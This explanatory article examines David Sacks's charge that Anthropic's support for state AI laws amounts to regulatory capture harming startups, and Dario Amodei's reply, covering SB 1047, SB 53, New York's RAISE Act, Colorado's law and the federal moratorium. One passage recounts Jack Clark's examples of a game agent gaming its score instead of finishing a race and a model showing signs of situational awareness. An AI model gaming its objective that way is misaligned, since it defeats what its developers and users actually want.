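# David Sacks's charge that Anthropic's regulatory agenda harms AI startups, and Dario Amodei's answer

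## What did David Sacks accuse Anthropic of?

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on artificial intelligence and cryptocurrency, accused the AI company Anthropic of stirring up fear of AI to get regulation that suits its own business. He wrote on the social network X that Anthropic "is running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem" (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, 2025). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disputed this in a statement a week later, and the two men were still arguing about it in August 2026. The quarrel is partly about personalities and party politics, but the central question is whether AI laws restrain the few companies that build the most powerful systems or mainly get in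 the way of smaller ones.

Sacks, an investor and former PayPal executive, co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017 and became President Trump's "AI and crypto czar" after the 2024 election. He was a special government employee, a status that allows at most 130 days of work in twelve months, and Bose reported for Reuters in March 2026 that he was giving up the job. He now co-chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a committee of outside experts. Almost all of its first thirteen members were current or former chief executives of technology companies, as Taylor noted in *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026).

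Anthropic makes the Claude models. Seven former OpenAI employees founded it in 2021, partly because they thought OpenAI had drifted from its original commitment to safety, according to PYMNTS's *Tensions Flare Between White House and Anthropic Over AI Regulation* (2025). The founders include Amodei and Jack Clark, a former technology journalist who was Anthropic's head of policy at the time of the post. Clark is now its Head of Public Benefit and leads a research group called the Anthropic Institute. Press reports often call Anthropic a startup, which can confuse readers of this dispute, but Kahn (2026), in *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*, put its value at $965 billion.

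### The essay that provoked the post

Sacks was replying to "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", an essay Clark had shared the day before. Clark first gave it as a talk at The Curve, a conference in Berkeley, and then published it in his newsletter as *Import AI 431* (2025). Clark thinks AI is "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He contrasts it with the shapes a child sees in a dark bedroom, which turn out to be a pile of clothes on a chair when the child turns on the light. Many people would like to believe that AI is only a pile of clothes, he says, and some are spending a great deal of money to persuade the public of it.

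Clark gives several reasons. Models have kept getting more capable as developers used more data and computing power, and he sees no technical obstacle to further progress. Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 4.5, then its new model, had shown a jump in signs of "situational awareness": the model sometimes acted as though it knew that it was a tool. AI systems had begun to write parts of the code for their own successors. A system can also pursue a goal its makers never intended. Clark's example is a video-game boat that he and Amodei wrote about in December 2016, when both worked at OpenAI. The software steering the boat had learned to collect points, so instead of finishing the race it kept circling through the same high-score barrel, setting the boat on fire each time. In the same talk, Clark describes himself as "deeply afraid" but also as an optimist about how far the technology will go and the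 chances of getting it to work for people.

The part about policy is short and rather mild. Clark wants AI companies to listen more to others, including labor groups and religious leaders. He urges the public to force the companies to share data on employment, mental health, child safety, and systems whose goals have gone wrong. He doesn't mention startups or name any bill or state. Sacks was therefore responding to Anthropic's record more than to the text itself. The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* traced the dispute to the company's support for SB 53, California's new transparency law for frontier developers. eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* (2025) summarised Bloomberg's coverage, which called that support a catalyst.

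One passage fits Sacks's reading. Clark says that public debate makes far more drastic policy possible than debate among experts, since "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things". He advises telling many more people what the laboratories are worried about. A reader who already suspects a campaign of fear will see something like one there. But Clark adds that policy should then come from asking those people how they feel, which would be a roundabout way to get a law that a company had already chosen. Anthropic had, however, already published its own transparency framework by then.

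### Capture, preemption and two kinds of startup

Regulatory capture occurs when a firm or an industry shapes regulation to serve itself rather than the public. Sometimes the resulting rules are weak. Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* gives the example of technology companies that lobbied state legislatures in the early 2020s to pass privacy laws the industry approved of. Sacks's charge instead concerns strict rules. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, explains the theory that Anthropic plays on fear of AI until the government adopts rules that only Anthropic can easily meet, which eliminates competition from other startups and from open models. A fixed compliance cost weighs more on smaller companies. If every developer had to pay $1 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue would pay 0.01 percent of it,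 while a company with $10 million would pay 10 percent.

However, a rule can cost some firms more than others without being a case of regulatory capture. Kahn points out that large restaurant chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than a family restaurant does, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with the rules. Someone who alleges capture has to show that the rule serves a firm at the public's expense.

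SB 53 concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Laws usually identify them by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Whether federal or state governments should write such laws is a separate dispute. Sacks has long wanted preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, arguing that a patchwork of state rules slows companies down. Anthropic says it would also prefer one federal standard, but it opposed the moratorium, a 2025 proposal in Congress to stop states from enforcing AI laws for up to ten years. Axios' *Anthropic tries to defuse White House backlash* (2025) identified that opposition as the point of friction between Anthropic and Sacks.

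The dispute also involves open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify the model. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *David Sacks Warns Anthropic Doesn't Want Competition* (2026), Sacks said in July 2026 that two American companies had taken the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.5 and trained it further on their own data. They were the coding startup Cursor and Thinking Machines, the company of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati.

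"Startup" covers two kinds of company here, and a law can treat them differently. An application startup builds products on other companies' models. For example, it might sell lawyers a tool that sends each question to Claude, and pay Anthropic for the answers. A challenger developer trains its own models and competes with Anthropic for customers. Cursor, as Sacks describes it, does both. Anthropic would gain from a rule that only challenger developers struggled to meet. It has no such reason to want a rule that burdens application startups, because they may be its customers and would buy less if they closed down or delayed a product.

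Sacks's post groups two kinds of company together as "the startup ecosystem". The capture theory depends on the victims being developers trying to compete with Anthropic. The complaint about a frenzy of state laws most naturally fits small companies that sell AI products in many states, and most such companies train no frontier model.

### Four claims in two sentences

The post contains four separate claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence:

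1. Anthropic uses fear as a means. This is about what the company says of AI's dangers, whether it believes it, and what it hopes to get by saying it.
2. Anthropic seeks regulatory capture. The test lies in the rules it has asked for: whom they cover, what they cost, and whether they leave Anthropic better placed against its rivals.
3. Anthropic is "principally responsible" for the state laws. That is a matter of cause, and depends on who wrote the bills, who pushed for them, and whether they would have passed without the company.
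4. The state laws damage startups. This is an economic claim, and the answer may differ between application startups and challenger developers.

Some of Sacks's claims could be true and others false, in almost any combination. State laws might hurt startups badly even if Anthropic had little to do with them, or Anthropic might have been decisive in passing a law that no startup ever notices. Much of the commentary in October 2025 was about whether Anthropic was sincere, but that doesn't settle whether its proposals favor it, since a company can believe every warning it issues and still ask for rules that happen to benefit it.

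The evidence leans toward Anthropic being sincere about AI safety. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) took Sacks's core claim to be that talk of AI safety is a commercial tactic. He rejected that claim, judging that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it", though he relied on his experience of companies and cited no documents. In his favor, Clark and Amodei published their worry about misdirected goals in 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed. Anthropic could still be using that worry to its advantage now. Albergotti also quotes Liron Shapira, a safety commentator who accepts that Anthropic's staff are worried but still calls the company hypocritical, because by continuing to build AI it makes it look acceptable for anyone to build it. Shapira wants less AI development, while Sacks wants more.

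Gizmodo saw little evidence that Anthropic had "single-handedly" caused the state laws. Sacks had made the weaker claim that Anthropic was the main cause, so the objection does not quite answer him.

### Clark's reply

Clark answered within a day or two, on X and in an interview with Bloomberg. The Decoder reported that he found the attack "perplexing" because Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and held a slightly different view in some. He said Anthropic had backed SB 53 because nothing was happening at the federal level, where large policy packages tend to move slowly. According to eWeek, he also asked whether Sacks, who said that regulation should be federal, had "published an approach for what federal regulation of AI could look like".

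In a passage that Gizmodo reproduced, Clark wrote that Anthropic had updated its views on regulation by working with startups, and said the same work had shown him the importance of a federal standard. He also argued that simple rules that exempt startups below certain thresholds could benefit "the entire ecosystem". He compared transparency rules to the labels on food and medicine, and feared that without something like them a crisis would lead to reactive and restrictive regulation, as he thought had happened with nuclear power.

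The remark about thresholds matters most because anyone can check it against the text of a law. If a law exempts startups, Sacks would need to show that it harms them indirectly. The remark about updated views is harder to use because Clark did not say which views had changed, or which startups had changed them. But he did concede that talking to startups had made Anthropic keener on a single federal standard, which would address Sacks's complaint about the burden of many differing state laws.

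### From startups to party politics

Sacks's complaint changed over the following week. On 15 October Bloomberg ran a column by Lee (2025), *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*. Sacks denied that the administration was targeting anyone, writing that "nothing could be further from the truth" and pointing out that the White House had recently approved Claude for government use, according to Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. He said Anthropic's own government affairs and media strategy was "to position itself consistently as a foe of the Trump administration".

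Sacks had some basis for his accusations. Amodei had supported Kamala Harris in the 2024 election and had likened Trump to a "feudal warlord". Anthropic refused to let agencies use its models for domestic surveillance. But the company had also praised the administration's AI Action Plan, and Amodei had attended an energy summit with Trump in Pennsylvania. Reports at the time, including Axios' *New AI battle*, emphasized Amodei's absence from White House events. Kahn later reported that the White House had not invited him to its September dinner for technology leaders, so his absence is weak evidence of hostility.

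On 20 October, Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and a large donor to the Democratic Party, defended Anthropic on X as "one of the good guys". He listed it with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the companies trying to deploy AI safely, and said that some other laboratories plainly disregarded safety and had bots that "sometimes go full-fascist". Many took this as a jab at xAI, Elon Musk's company. Hoffman disclosed that his venture firm, Greylock, has invested in Anthropic. He vouched for the company's conduct but did not address who caused the state laws or how they affect startups.

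Sacks did not address those questions either. He called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk replied "Indeed". 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* quotes Sacks as saying the real issue was that Anthropic meant to "backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations" through California and other Democratic-voting "Blue states". "Woke AI" is the administration's term for models with a left-wing slant. In those same days, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, accused AI safety groups of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through their influence in California.

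This accusation differs from the one Sacks made on 14 October, and it calls for a different answer. If state AI laws harm startups, a legislature can fix that by exempting small companies. No exemption would satisfy someone who objects that California is exporting its politics, or that one state is legislating for the other forty-nine, because those objections don't depend on company size. Sacks may well hold both accusations sincerely. But by 20 October he was calling the political one the real issue, and Amodei's statement the next day had to address both.

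### Critics who trusted neither side

Several journalists thought that Sacks had a point but was the wrong person to make it. 404 Media wrote that many of the industry's harshest critics would agree with him that talk of frightening AI is self-serving, because it makes the companies seem more powerful and valuable, and that some would agree that the companies use it to shape regulation in their favor. But it said the argument would have been more compelling from someone other than Sacks and Musk, who had found a more direct way to influence policy by working for the President. Gizmodo called regulatory capture in AI "a real concern" and noted that Anthropic had spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times as much as in the previous quarter. It also questioned Sacks's own ties to AI companies through Craft Ventures. In a second article, *Anthropic Wants to Get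 the White House Off Its Back*, Gizmodo suspected that opponents of all regulation were protecting their own money when they professed concern for humanity.

Axios asked whether Sacks could complain of regulatory capture when he and others on the White House AI team came from wealthy Silicon Valley interests, and whether Anthropic could speak of "appropriate fear" while it raised and spent billions to advance AI. Both are fair questions about motive, but the answers wouldn't help us much in judging the laws. Either side could be right about a rule even if its reasons for supporting or opposing it are selfish.

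Sacks's charge was not new in 2025, which counts a little in his favor. Kahn reports that in 2023 Sacks was already warning on the *All-In* podcast, which he co-hosts, that the leading AI laboratories would push for regulations that only they could comply with. He had no government post then, and he was speaking of the laboratories in general. In October 2025, he singled out Anthropic and blamed it for laws that states had passed.

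Sacks has since changed his target again. In July 2026 he objected to calls to treat Chinese open-weight models as tainted by intellectual property theft, which he said would put a dagger through the heart of American open-source development, and he accused Anthropic of not wanting the competition. In August he attacked the idea of a federal regulator, calling it "a DMV for AI" after the state offices that license American drivers. He argued that models would have to wait for testing and approval while China's developers carried on without such constraints. In September, after Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon's resignation set off new demands for regulation, Sacks suggested that the resignation had been "orchestrated", Hallas (2026) reports in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*.

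## Which bills and legislative fights was he referring to?

Sacks named no bill in his post of 14 October. The best evidence of what he meant is an episode of the *All-In* podcast, which MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, summarised. In the episode, Sacks tied the states' "regulatory frenzy" to two laws, California's SB 53 and a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems. He had little against SB 53 by itself, but he complained that if every state wrote its own reporting rules, startups would have to keep up with fifty sets of reports and deadlines. The European Union, he said, had at least tried to settle on one authority. He was much harsher about Colorado's law, which he said would lead to "woke AI".

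Sacks also had the moratorium in mind. When he denied that the administration was targeting Anthropic, he listed the company's offences, which according to Crypto News Navigator included several opinion articles against the moratorium. His later post about a "backdoor" through Democratic states mentioned California but no particular law. 404 Media reasonably inferred that he meant SB 53 and Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium.

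California's SB 1047, which failed in 2024, and New York's RAISE Act are also relevant, although Sacks did not mention them in these remarks. Both bills concern frontier models, and Anthropic's response to them helps show what kind of regulation it wanted.

### SB 1047

In 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, proposed SB 1047, an AI safety bill. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Their developers would have had to set up safety procedures before training, assess the risks of the finished model and submit to outside audits. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would have overseen them.

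In a letter of 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told the Assembly Appropriations Committee that it would commit to supporting the bill only if legislators accepted all of its proposed amendments. It mainly objected to what it called pre-harm enforcement, which would let the state sue a company over an inadequate safety plan even if no harm had occurred. Anthropic argued that researchers were still finding out which safety measures worked, and that a state agency could easily guess wrong. It wanted each developer above the $100 million threshold to design and publish its own safety plan. Under its proposal, the state would act against companies that failed to publish a plan or lied about it. If a catastrophe happened, a poor plan would count against the company in court.

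Some of the amendments would have helped companies much smaller than Anthropic. The company warned that the Frontier Model Division might harm "the startup ecosystem or independent developers", and asked legislators to abolish it. It also proposed that a company adapting someone else's model should count as the developer of a new one only if it spent at least $10 million or 10 percent of the original cost, whichever was greater. Anthropic wrote the letter almost fifteen months before Sacks's post, so it was not responding to him. Other amendments would have helped Anthropic itself, for example by giving developers 15 days rather than 72 hours to report a safety incident. The letter as a whole fits badly with the theory that Anthropic wanted strict rules that only it could meet. It fits better with the other kind of regulatory capture, in which an industry obtains weak rules, although Anthropic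 was also asking for liability that most of its competitors did not want.

The Appropriations Committee adopted many of the amendments and rejected many others. It removed the Frontier Model Division and narrowed the state's power to act before any harm occurred. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on 21 August that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain of this (Anthropic, 2024). The company thought that businesses like itself could manage the burden and said that the bill largely exempted smaller ones. It still worried about the state attorney general's power to seek court orders before any harm occurred, and about a state agency's power to set binding requirements for auditors.

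The letter is more guarded than an endorsement, though some people remember it as one. Astral Codex Ten, a blog that took the supporters' side, described Anthropic as having "dithered" before coming out in support. Amodei later told KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, that the company had "mixed feelings" about the bill, though Clark had called it "a promising first step".

Most large AI companies opposed SB 1047. Google and Meta wrote to Wiener with their concerns, and OpenAI said that the federal government should regulate AI, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener that the bill would hinder investment and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress also opposed it. Its supporters included the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit,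 and Elon Musk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Musk, who took Sacks's side in October 2025, had thus supported the bill more firmly than Anthropic had.

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, for a reason nearly the reverse of Sacks's complaint. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) argued that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a company was using its system in a high-risk setting. But he wrote that a California-only approach might well be warranted if Congress did nothing, and he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks in the previous thirty days.

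### The moratorium

The fight moved to Congress in the spring of 2025, when House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on enforcing state AI laws into the One Big Beautiful Bill, President Trump's tax and spending package. eWeek's *Anthropic Feud With the White House Exposes Deep Divide on AI Oversight* (2025) reports that the White House backed the moratorium.

Amodei argued against the moratorium in an opinion article in the *New York Times* on 5 June 2025. He thought a ten-year ban was too blunt for a technology changing so quickly, and proposed that Congress require developers of the most powerful models to publish how they test for and reduce serious risks. He gave the same reason in October in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025), saying that the moratorium would have blocked state action and offered no federal alternative.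 He noted that many other organisations had also opposed it.

The House passed a version of the provision that banned states outright from enforcing their AI laws. Senator Ted Cruz rewrote it for the Senate so that states would have to leave those laws unenforced if they took federal broadband money. At the end of June, he and Senator Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the period from ten years to five and to exempt some laws, including laws to protect children, but Blackburn soon withdrew her support and the compromise collapsed. On 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the ten-year version, with the broadband condition, from the bill.

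Sacks did not mention Anthropic when he explained the defeat on the podcast. He called the moratorium "well-intentioned and well-motivated" but said that Republicans did not want to be seen supporting "Big Tech", which he accuses of censoring them during the COVID-19 pandemic. He said the defeat benefited the Democratic states, which were ahead in regulating AI.

The moratorium may still matter more to Sacks's charge against Anthropic than any single state bill. It would have discouraged or stopped states from enforcing a wide range of AI laws, including laws unrelated to frontier models. By opposing it, Anthropic was defending the states' power to pass laws that the company itself might not have liked. It was also accepting a patchwork of state laws until Congress wrote the single federal standard that Amodei preferred.

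### Anthropic's proposal and SB 53

On 7 July 2025, six days after the Senate vote, Anthropic published its own transparency framework. It would require the largest developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks and a summary of their tests on each new model, and to tell the truth about both. It would exempt small developers, and Anthropic suggested a revenue threshold of around $100 million a year. Anthropic preferred a federal law, but wrote that a state could adopt the framework too.

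Wiener was by then far along with SB 53, a successor to SB 1047. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom had asked a working group to advise on regulating frontier models. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Anthropic has since hired Cuéllar as its first Chief Global Affairs Officer. The group recommended greater transparency and a system for reporting incidents in its final report of June 2025, and Wiener told KQED that he had crafted SB 53 to match its findings.

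The new bill was much weaker than the old one. The weekly AI newsletter Transformer called it a "watered-down successor" in *SB 53 might actually pass*. It requires the largest frontier developers to publish safety plans but lets them decide what the plans contain. Over the summer, legislators narrowed it further in response to opponents. They dropped a requirement for independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for the heaviest duties from $100 million to $500 million, according to the bill analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

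Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the last of these amendments, the first large AI company to do so. In its letter of support, it contrasted the bill's disclosure rules with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It wrote that the bill would formalise what Anthropic and several competitors already did, and warned that without a law companies might cut back their safety programs to compete. Five weeks before Sacks made his charge, Amodei told KQED that the bill could have gone further but that he liked its distinction between large and small companies, and that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it.

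Anthropic fully supported SB 53, a weaker bill than SB 1047, which it had only half-supported. SB 53 also falls short of what Anthropic had called essential in 2024. In his August letter to Newsom that year, Amodei argued that transparency alone might let companies publish very weak plans and risk only public disapproval. He wanted a stronger incentive, such as greater liability for catastrophes. SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own published plan, but it does not include SB 1047's liability for catastrophic harm.

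The main business groups objected to SB 53, partly because it exempted small companies. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, said they would oppose the bill unless legislators amended it. They wanted its requirements to depend on a model's risk rather than its developer's size, and cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as evidence that a small company could build an influential and potentially risky model. Newsom's working group had also cautioned against thresholds based on developer size. The groups also asked for a clear statement that a frontier developer would not be responsible for a model that an unrelated company had substantially modified. The Chamber of Progress, another industry group, opposed the bill outright.

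Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. OpenAI, which had not supported the bill, said afterwards that it could "live with it", according to The Decoder. Sacks published his accusation fifteen days after the signing.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed its own bill on frontier models, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Like SB 53, it required developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, but it was stricter in some ways. As first passed, it gave developers 72 hours to report an incident and allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation of its transparency rules and $30 million for later ones.

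Anthropic did not endorse that version. Clark wrote on X in June that the company had no official position, but that he thought the bill was too broad and feared that large fines for minor violations could endanger smaller companies. Andrew Gounardes, the state senator who sponsored it, replied that the bill did not apply to small companies. Anthropic was again raising the interests of smaller companies, several months before Sacks accused it of harming them.

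Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to SB 53. The amended law keeps the 72-hour deadline but limits fines to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Anthropic and OpenAI both expressed support and repeated that they wanted a federal law. When Sacks wrote about a regulatory frenzy, RAISE was still unsigned and Anthropic had publicly criticised it. He could have counted it as part of the frenzy, but it is weak evidence that Anthropic was responsible for the frenzy.

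### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to companies that train frontier models, while Colorado's law covers much more of the economy. It applies to AI systems that help make important decisions about people, such as who gets a mortgage or a job, and it places duties on both developers and deployers, the businesses that use such systems. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the law requires both groups to disclose certain information. A startup that sells software for screening job applicants might have to comply even if it has never trained a model. Illinois also has a law against discrimination through employers' use of AI, for example in hiring and promotion.

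Sacks objected to Colorado's law on both practical and political grounds. The law covers disparate impact, which occurs when a system applies the same rule to everyone but leaves a protected group, such as women or an ethnic minority, worse off. In a television interview in December 2025, Sacks complained that the AI developer would be liable as well as the business that made the decision. Fox Business' *White House AI czar blasts blue states for inserting 'woke ideology'* reports that he asked how a developer could be expected to know what every customer would do with its model. He expected developers to add a "DEI layer" (for diversity, equity and inclusion) that would alter a model's answers, which he thought raised serious free-speech concerns. He also said that the country did not need "1,000 bills at the state level".

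The worry about liability is reasonable for a startup, which may have neither the lawyers nor the information to foresee every use of its product. But Anthropic has the same worry, because it sells general-purpose models to many businesses and cannot know everything they do with them.

Anthropic does not appear to have taken a public position on Colorado's law. In his October statement, Amodei discussed SB 53 and the moratorium but not Colorado. The company's letters on SB 1047 are about catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, which it considered more serious than other AI risks and the least likely to be handled well by the market. Anthropic's only clear connection to Colorado's law is its opposition to the moratorium, which could have kept the state from enforcing the law. That gives Sacks some support, because a company that opposes a ban on state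 laws bears a little responsibility for the laws that survive, but it falls far short of making Anthropic "principally responsible" for them.

Sacks most strongly attacked Colorado's law, which Anthropic did not promote. Anthropic did promote SB 53, but he was prepared to accept that law on its own. Neither law was in force when he wrote that the frenzy "is damaging" startups. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Colorado had postponed its law until 30 June 2026. Any damage the two laws had done by October 2025 must have come from companies preparing for them or investors worrying about them.

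### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, which the Senate had refused to block in July. He directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. States with laws on that list could lose some federal broadband funding. Trump also asked Sacks and Michael Kratsios, the President's science adviser, to recommend a federal law that would override state laws, except on some subjects such as child safety. The order cites Colorado's law as an example of what the administration wanted to stop. Because a president cannot cancel a state law himself, the order's effect depended largely on the courts and Congress.

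Sacks presented the order as help for startups. In a television interview the next day, reported in Bloomberg's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting California* (2025), he said that fifty states running in fifty directions would be hard on "small companies and startups, especially innovators". According to the headline, he was unsure whether the administration would target California, although SB 53 had been central to his quarrel with Anthropic two months earlier.

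On 24 April 2026, the federal government moved to join a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI to block Colorado's AI law. The Justice Department argued that the law violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because it requires companies to prevent unintended disparate impact while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity. xAI also argued that the law is too vague and burdens interstate commerce, according to *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, a summary by the law firm Jenner & Block. Sacks said of the case that models "should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI", which repeats the political complaint of October 2025 rather than the one about startups.

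xAI had already sued over a different California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to disclose information about their training data. A district court refused to suspend that law while the case went on, and xAI appealed.

In March 2026 the White House published its framework for a federal law. The American Conservative, which approved of the framework, said it would override state laws that place "undue burdens" on developers and leave oversight to existing sectors rather than create a large AI regulator. Congress did not quickly take it up. By June, according to Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power*, the White House was reportedly offering to support measures to protect children online in return for preemption of some state AI laws.

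States had continued to legislate. Hashim argued in May, in *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, that every new state law strengthened safety advocates' position in negotiations over a federal law. He wrote that some people were already discussing how states could go further, with safety standards, auditor accreditation and mandatory third-party evaluations. California's legislators had removed a requirement for independent audits from SB 53 less than a year earlier.

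## How did Dario Amodei answer?

Amodei replied on 21 October 2025, a week after Sacks's post, in a statement on Anthropic's website. He did not name Sacks and referred only to a "recent uptick in inaccurate claims" about the company's positions, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pushes Back After Criticism From White House Official* (2025) and Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* reported the statement as a response to him.

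Much of the statement answers the accusation that Anthropic is hostile to the Trump administration. Amodei mentions a two-year, $200 million agreement with the Department of War, an offer to provide Claude to federal agencies for $1, and former Trump officials on the company's advisory council. In response to the complaint about "woke AI", he cites a study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, which found Anthropic's main model at the time less politically biased than most competitors' models. He concedes that no AI model is perfectly balanced. None of these points concern startups, which he discusses in the passages on regulation.

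### The arguments about regulation

Amodei says that Anthropic disagreed with "a single proposed amendment" in the One Big Beautiful Bill, the moratorium, and that the Senate voted it down 99–1. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the company opposes whatever Trump does. The margin also makes it harder to blame Anthropic in particular for the survival of state AI laws. But the moratorium was the one measure that would have dealt with the laws Sacks was complaining about, so Anthropic had taken the other side on the question that divided the two men.

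He then says that Anthropic has long preferred a uniform federal approach to a patchwork of state laws, and that he had proposed a federal standard months earlier. This partly answers Sacks's complaint that startups would have to keep up with fifty sets of reports, but Anthropic's preference doesn't help a startup that has to comply with several state laws this year. Axios noted that both sides supported some sort of federal policy. But Amodei thought AI was moving too fast to wait for Congress, so he supported a state law in the meantime, whereas Sacks wanted to stop the states first.

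Amodei's most direct reply to the claim that state laws damage startups is about SB 53, which he says exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He says Anthropic supported this exemption to protect startups and "proposed an early version of it". The record supports him on this last point. In its July 2025 framework, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, Anthropic suggested a threshold of $1 billion a year in research or capital spending as an alternative to the $100 million revenue threshold, and asked startups what the thresholds should be. Anthropic also praised the exemptions when it endorsed SB 53 in September, so Amodei did not invent this argument in response to Sacks.

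However, the revenue threshold Anthropic suggested was only a fifth of the one California adopted. A frontier developer with $200 million in revenue would have exceeded Anthropic's threshold but is exempt from SB 53's heaviest duties. Legislators deserve the credit for the higher threshold. The exemption also isn't evidence about other state laws, such as the Colorado law that Sacks attacked most strongly.

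Amodei's last argument on regulation responds to people who had told him that state AI laws could slow American companies and let China take the lead. He says the real danger is selling China advanced chips that it cannot make itself, and adds that Anthropic gives up revenue by refusing to serve companies under Chinese control. This does not answer any of the four claims in Sacks's post. State laws could harm startups even if chip sales were the greater threat to American leadership.

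Sacks also extended his objections to Anthropic's position on chips. On the *All-In* podcast of 27 March 2026, he said that Anthropic wanted a "permissioning regime in Washington for chips and models", in which companies would need the government's permission to release a model or sell AI chips abroad. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative outlet that shares his view of the company, reports that he also thought Anthropic's motive might be ideology rather than a wish to shut out future competitors. That would be a considerable concession. A company can benefit from rules that it wants for ideological reasons, but "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" implies that it wants the rules because they benefit it.

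In October, Amodei barely responded to the charge of fear-mongering, saying only that Anthropic tries to speak honestly about risks and benefits. He also said very little about who caused the state laws. His later writing makes Sacks's charge about those laws harder to dismiss. In January 2026 he described Anthropic as "supporting and helping to craft" SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he was crediting the company with helping to pass both laws and a third in Illinois, SB 315. Helping is much less than being "principally responsible", but these remarks are better evidence for Sacks's claim than anything in Sacks's own post.

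### Startups as customers

Amodei's best-known argument in the statement is that startups are "among our most important customers". He says Anthropic works with tens of thousands of them and partners with hundreds of accelerators and venture capital firms, and concludes that "damaging that ecosystem makes no sense for us". This argument concerns motive, so it mainly addresses the claim of regulatory capture. It is weaker evidence about the laws' effects, because a company can mistakenly support a law that hurts its customers.

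The argument is sound for application startups, because Anthropic loses income if compliance costs close a business that pays to use Claude. Anthropic has also tried to create such customers. In 2024 it launched the Anthology Fund with the venture firm Menlo Ventures. Menlo set aside $100 million to invest in young AI companies, and Anthropic supplied credits for using Claude. Amodei does not say how much of Anthropic's revenue comes from startups, so his answer does not show how much the company stood to lose.

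But the argument leaves out challenger developers, the companies that the capture theory is about. They may buy little or nothing from Anthropic, so Anthropic would lose almost nothing if a law ruined them. It might even be able to charge its own customers more, since application startups with fewer models to choose from have less power to bargain over price. Anthropic could therefore care about the startups that buy from it and still be glad to see other developers struggle.

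Anthropic has sometimes put competition ahead of a startup customer. Its commercial terms forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products or train competing models. In June 2025 Varun Mohan, then chief executive of the coding startup Windsurf, said Anthropic had cut off nearly all of Windsurf's direct access to Claude's models with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. Many suppliers would have done the same, and the decision had nothing to do with regulation. But it suggests that Anthropic's interest in a startup's success can end quickly once a rival is involved.

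### The essays of 2026

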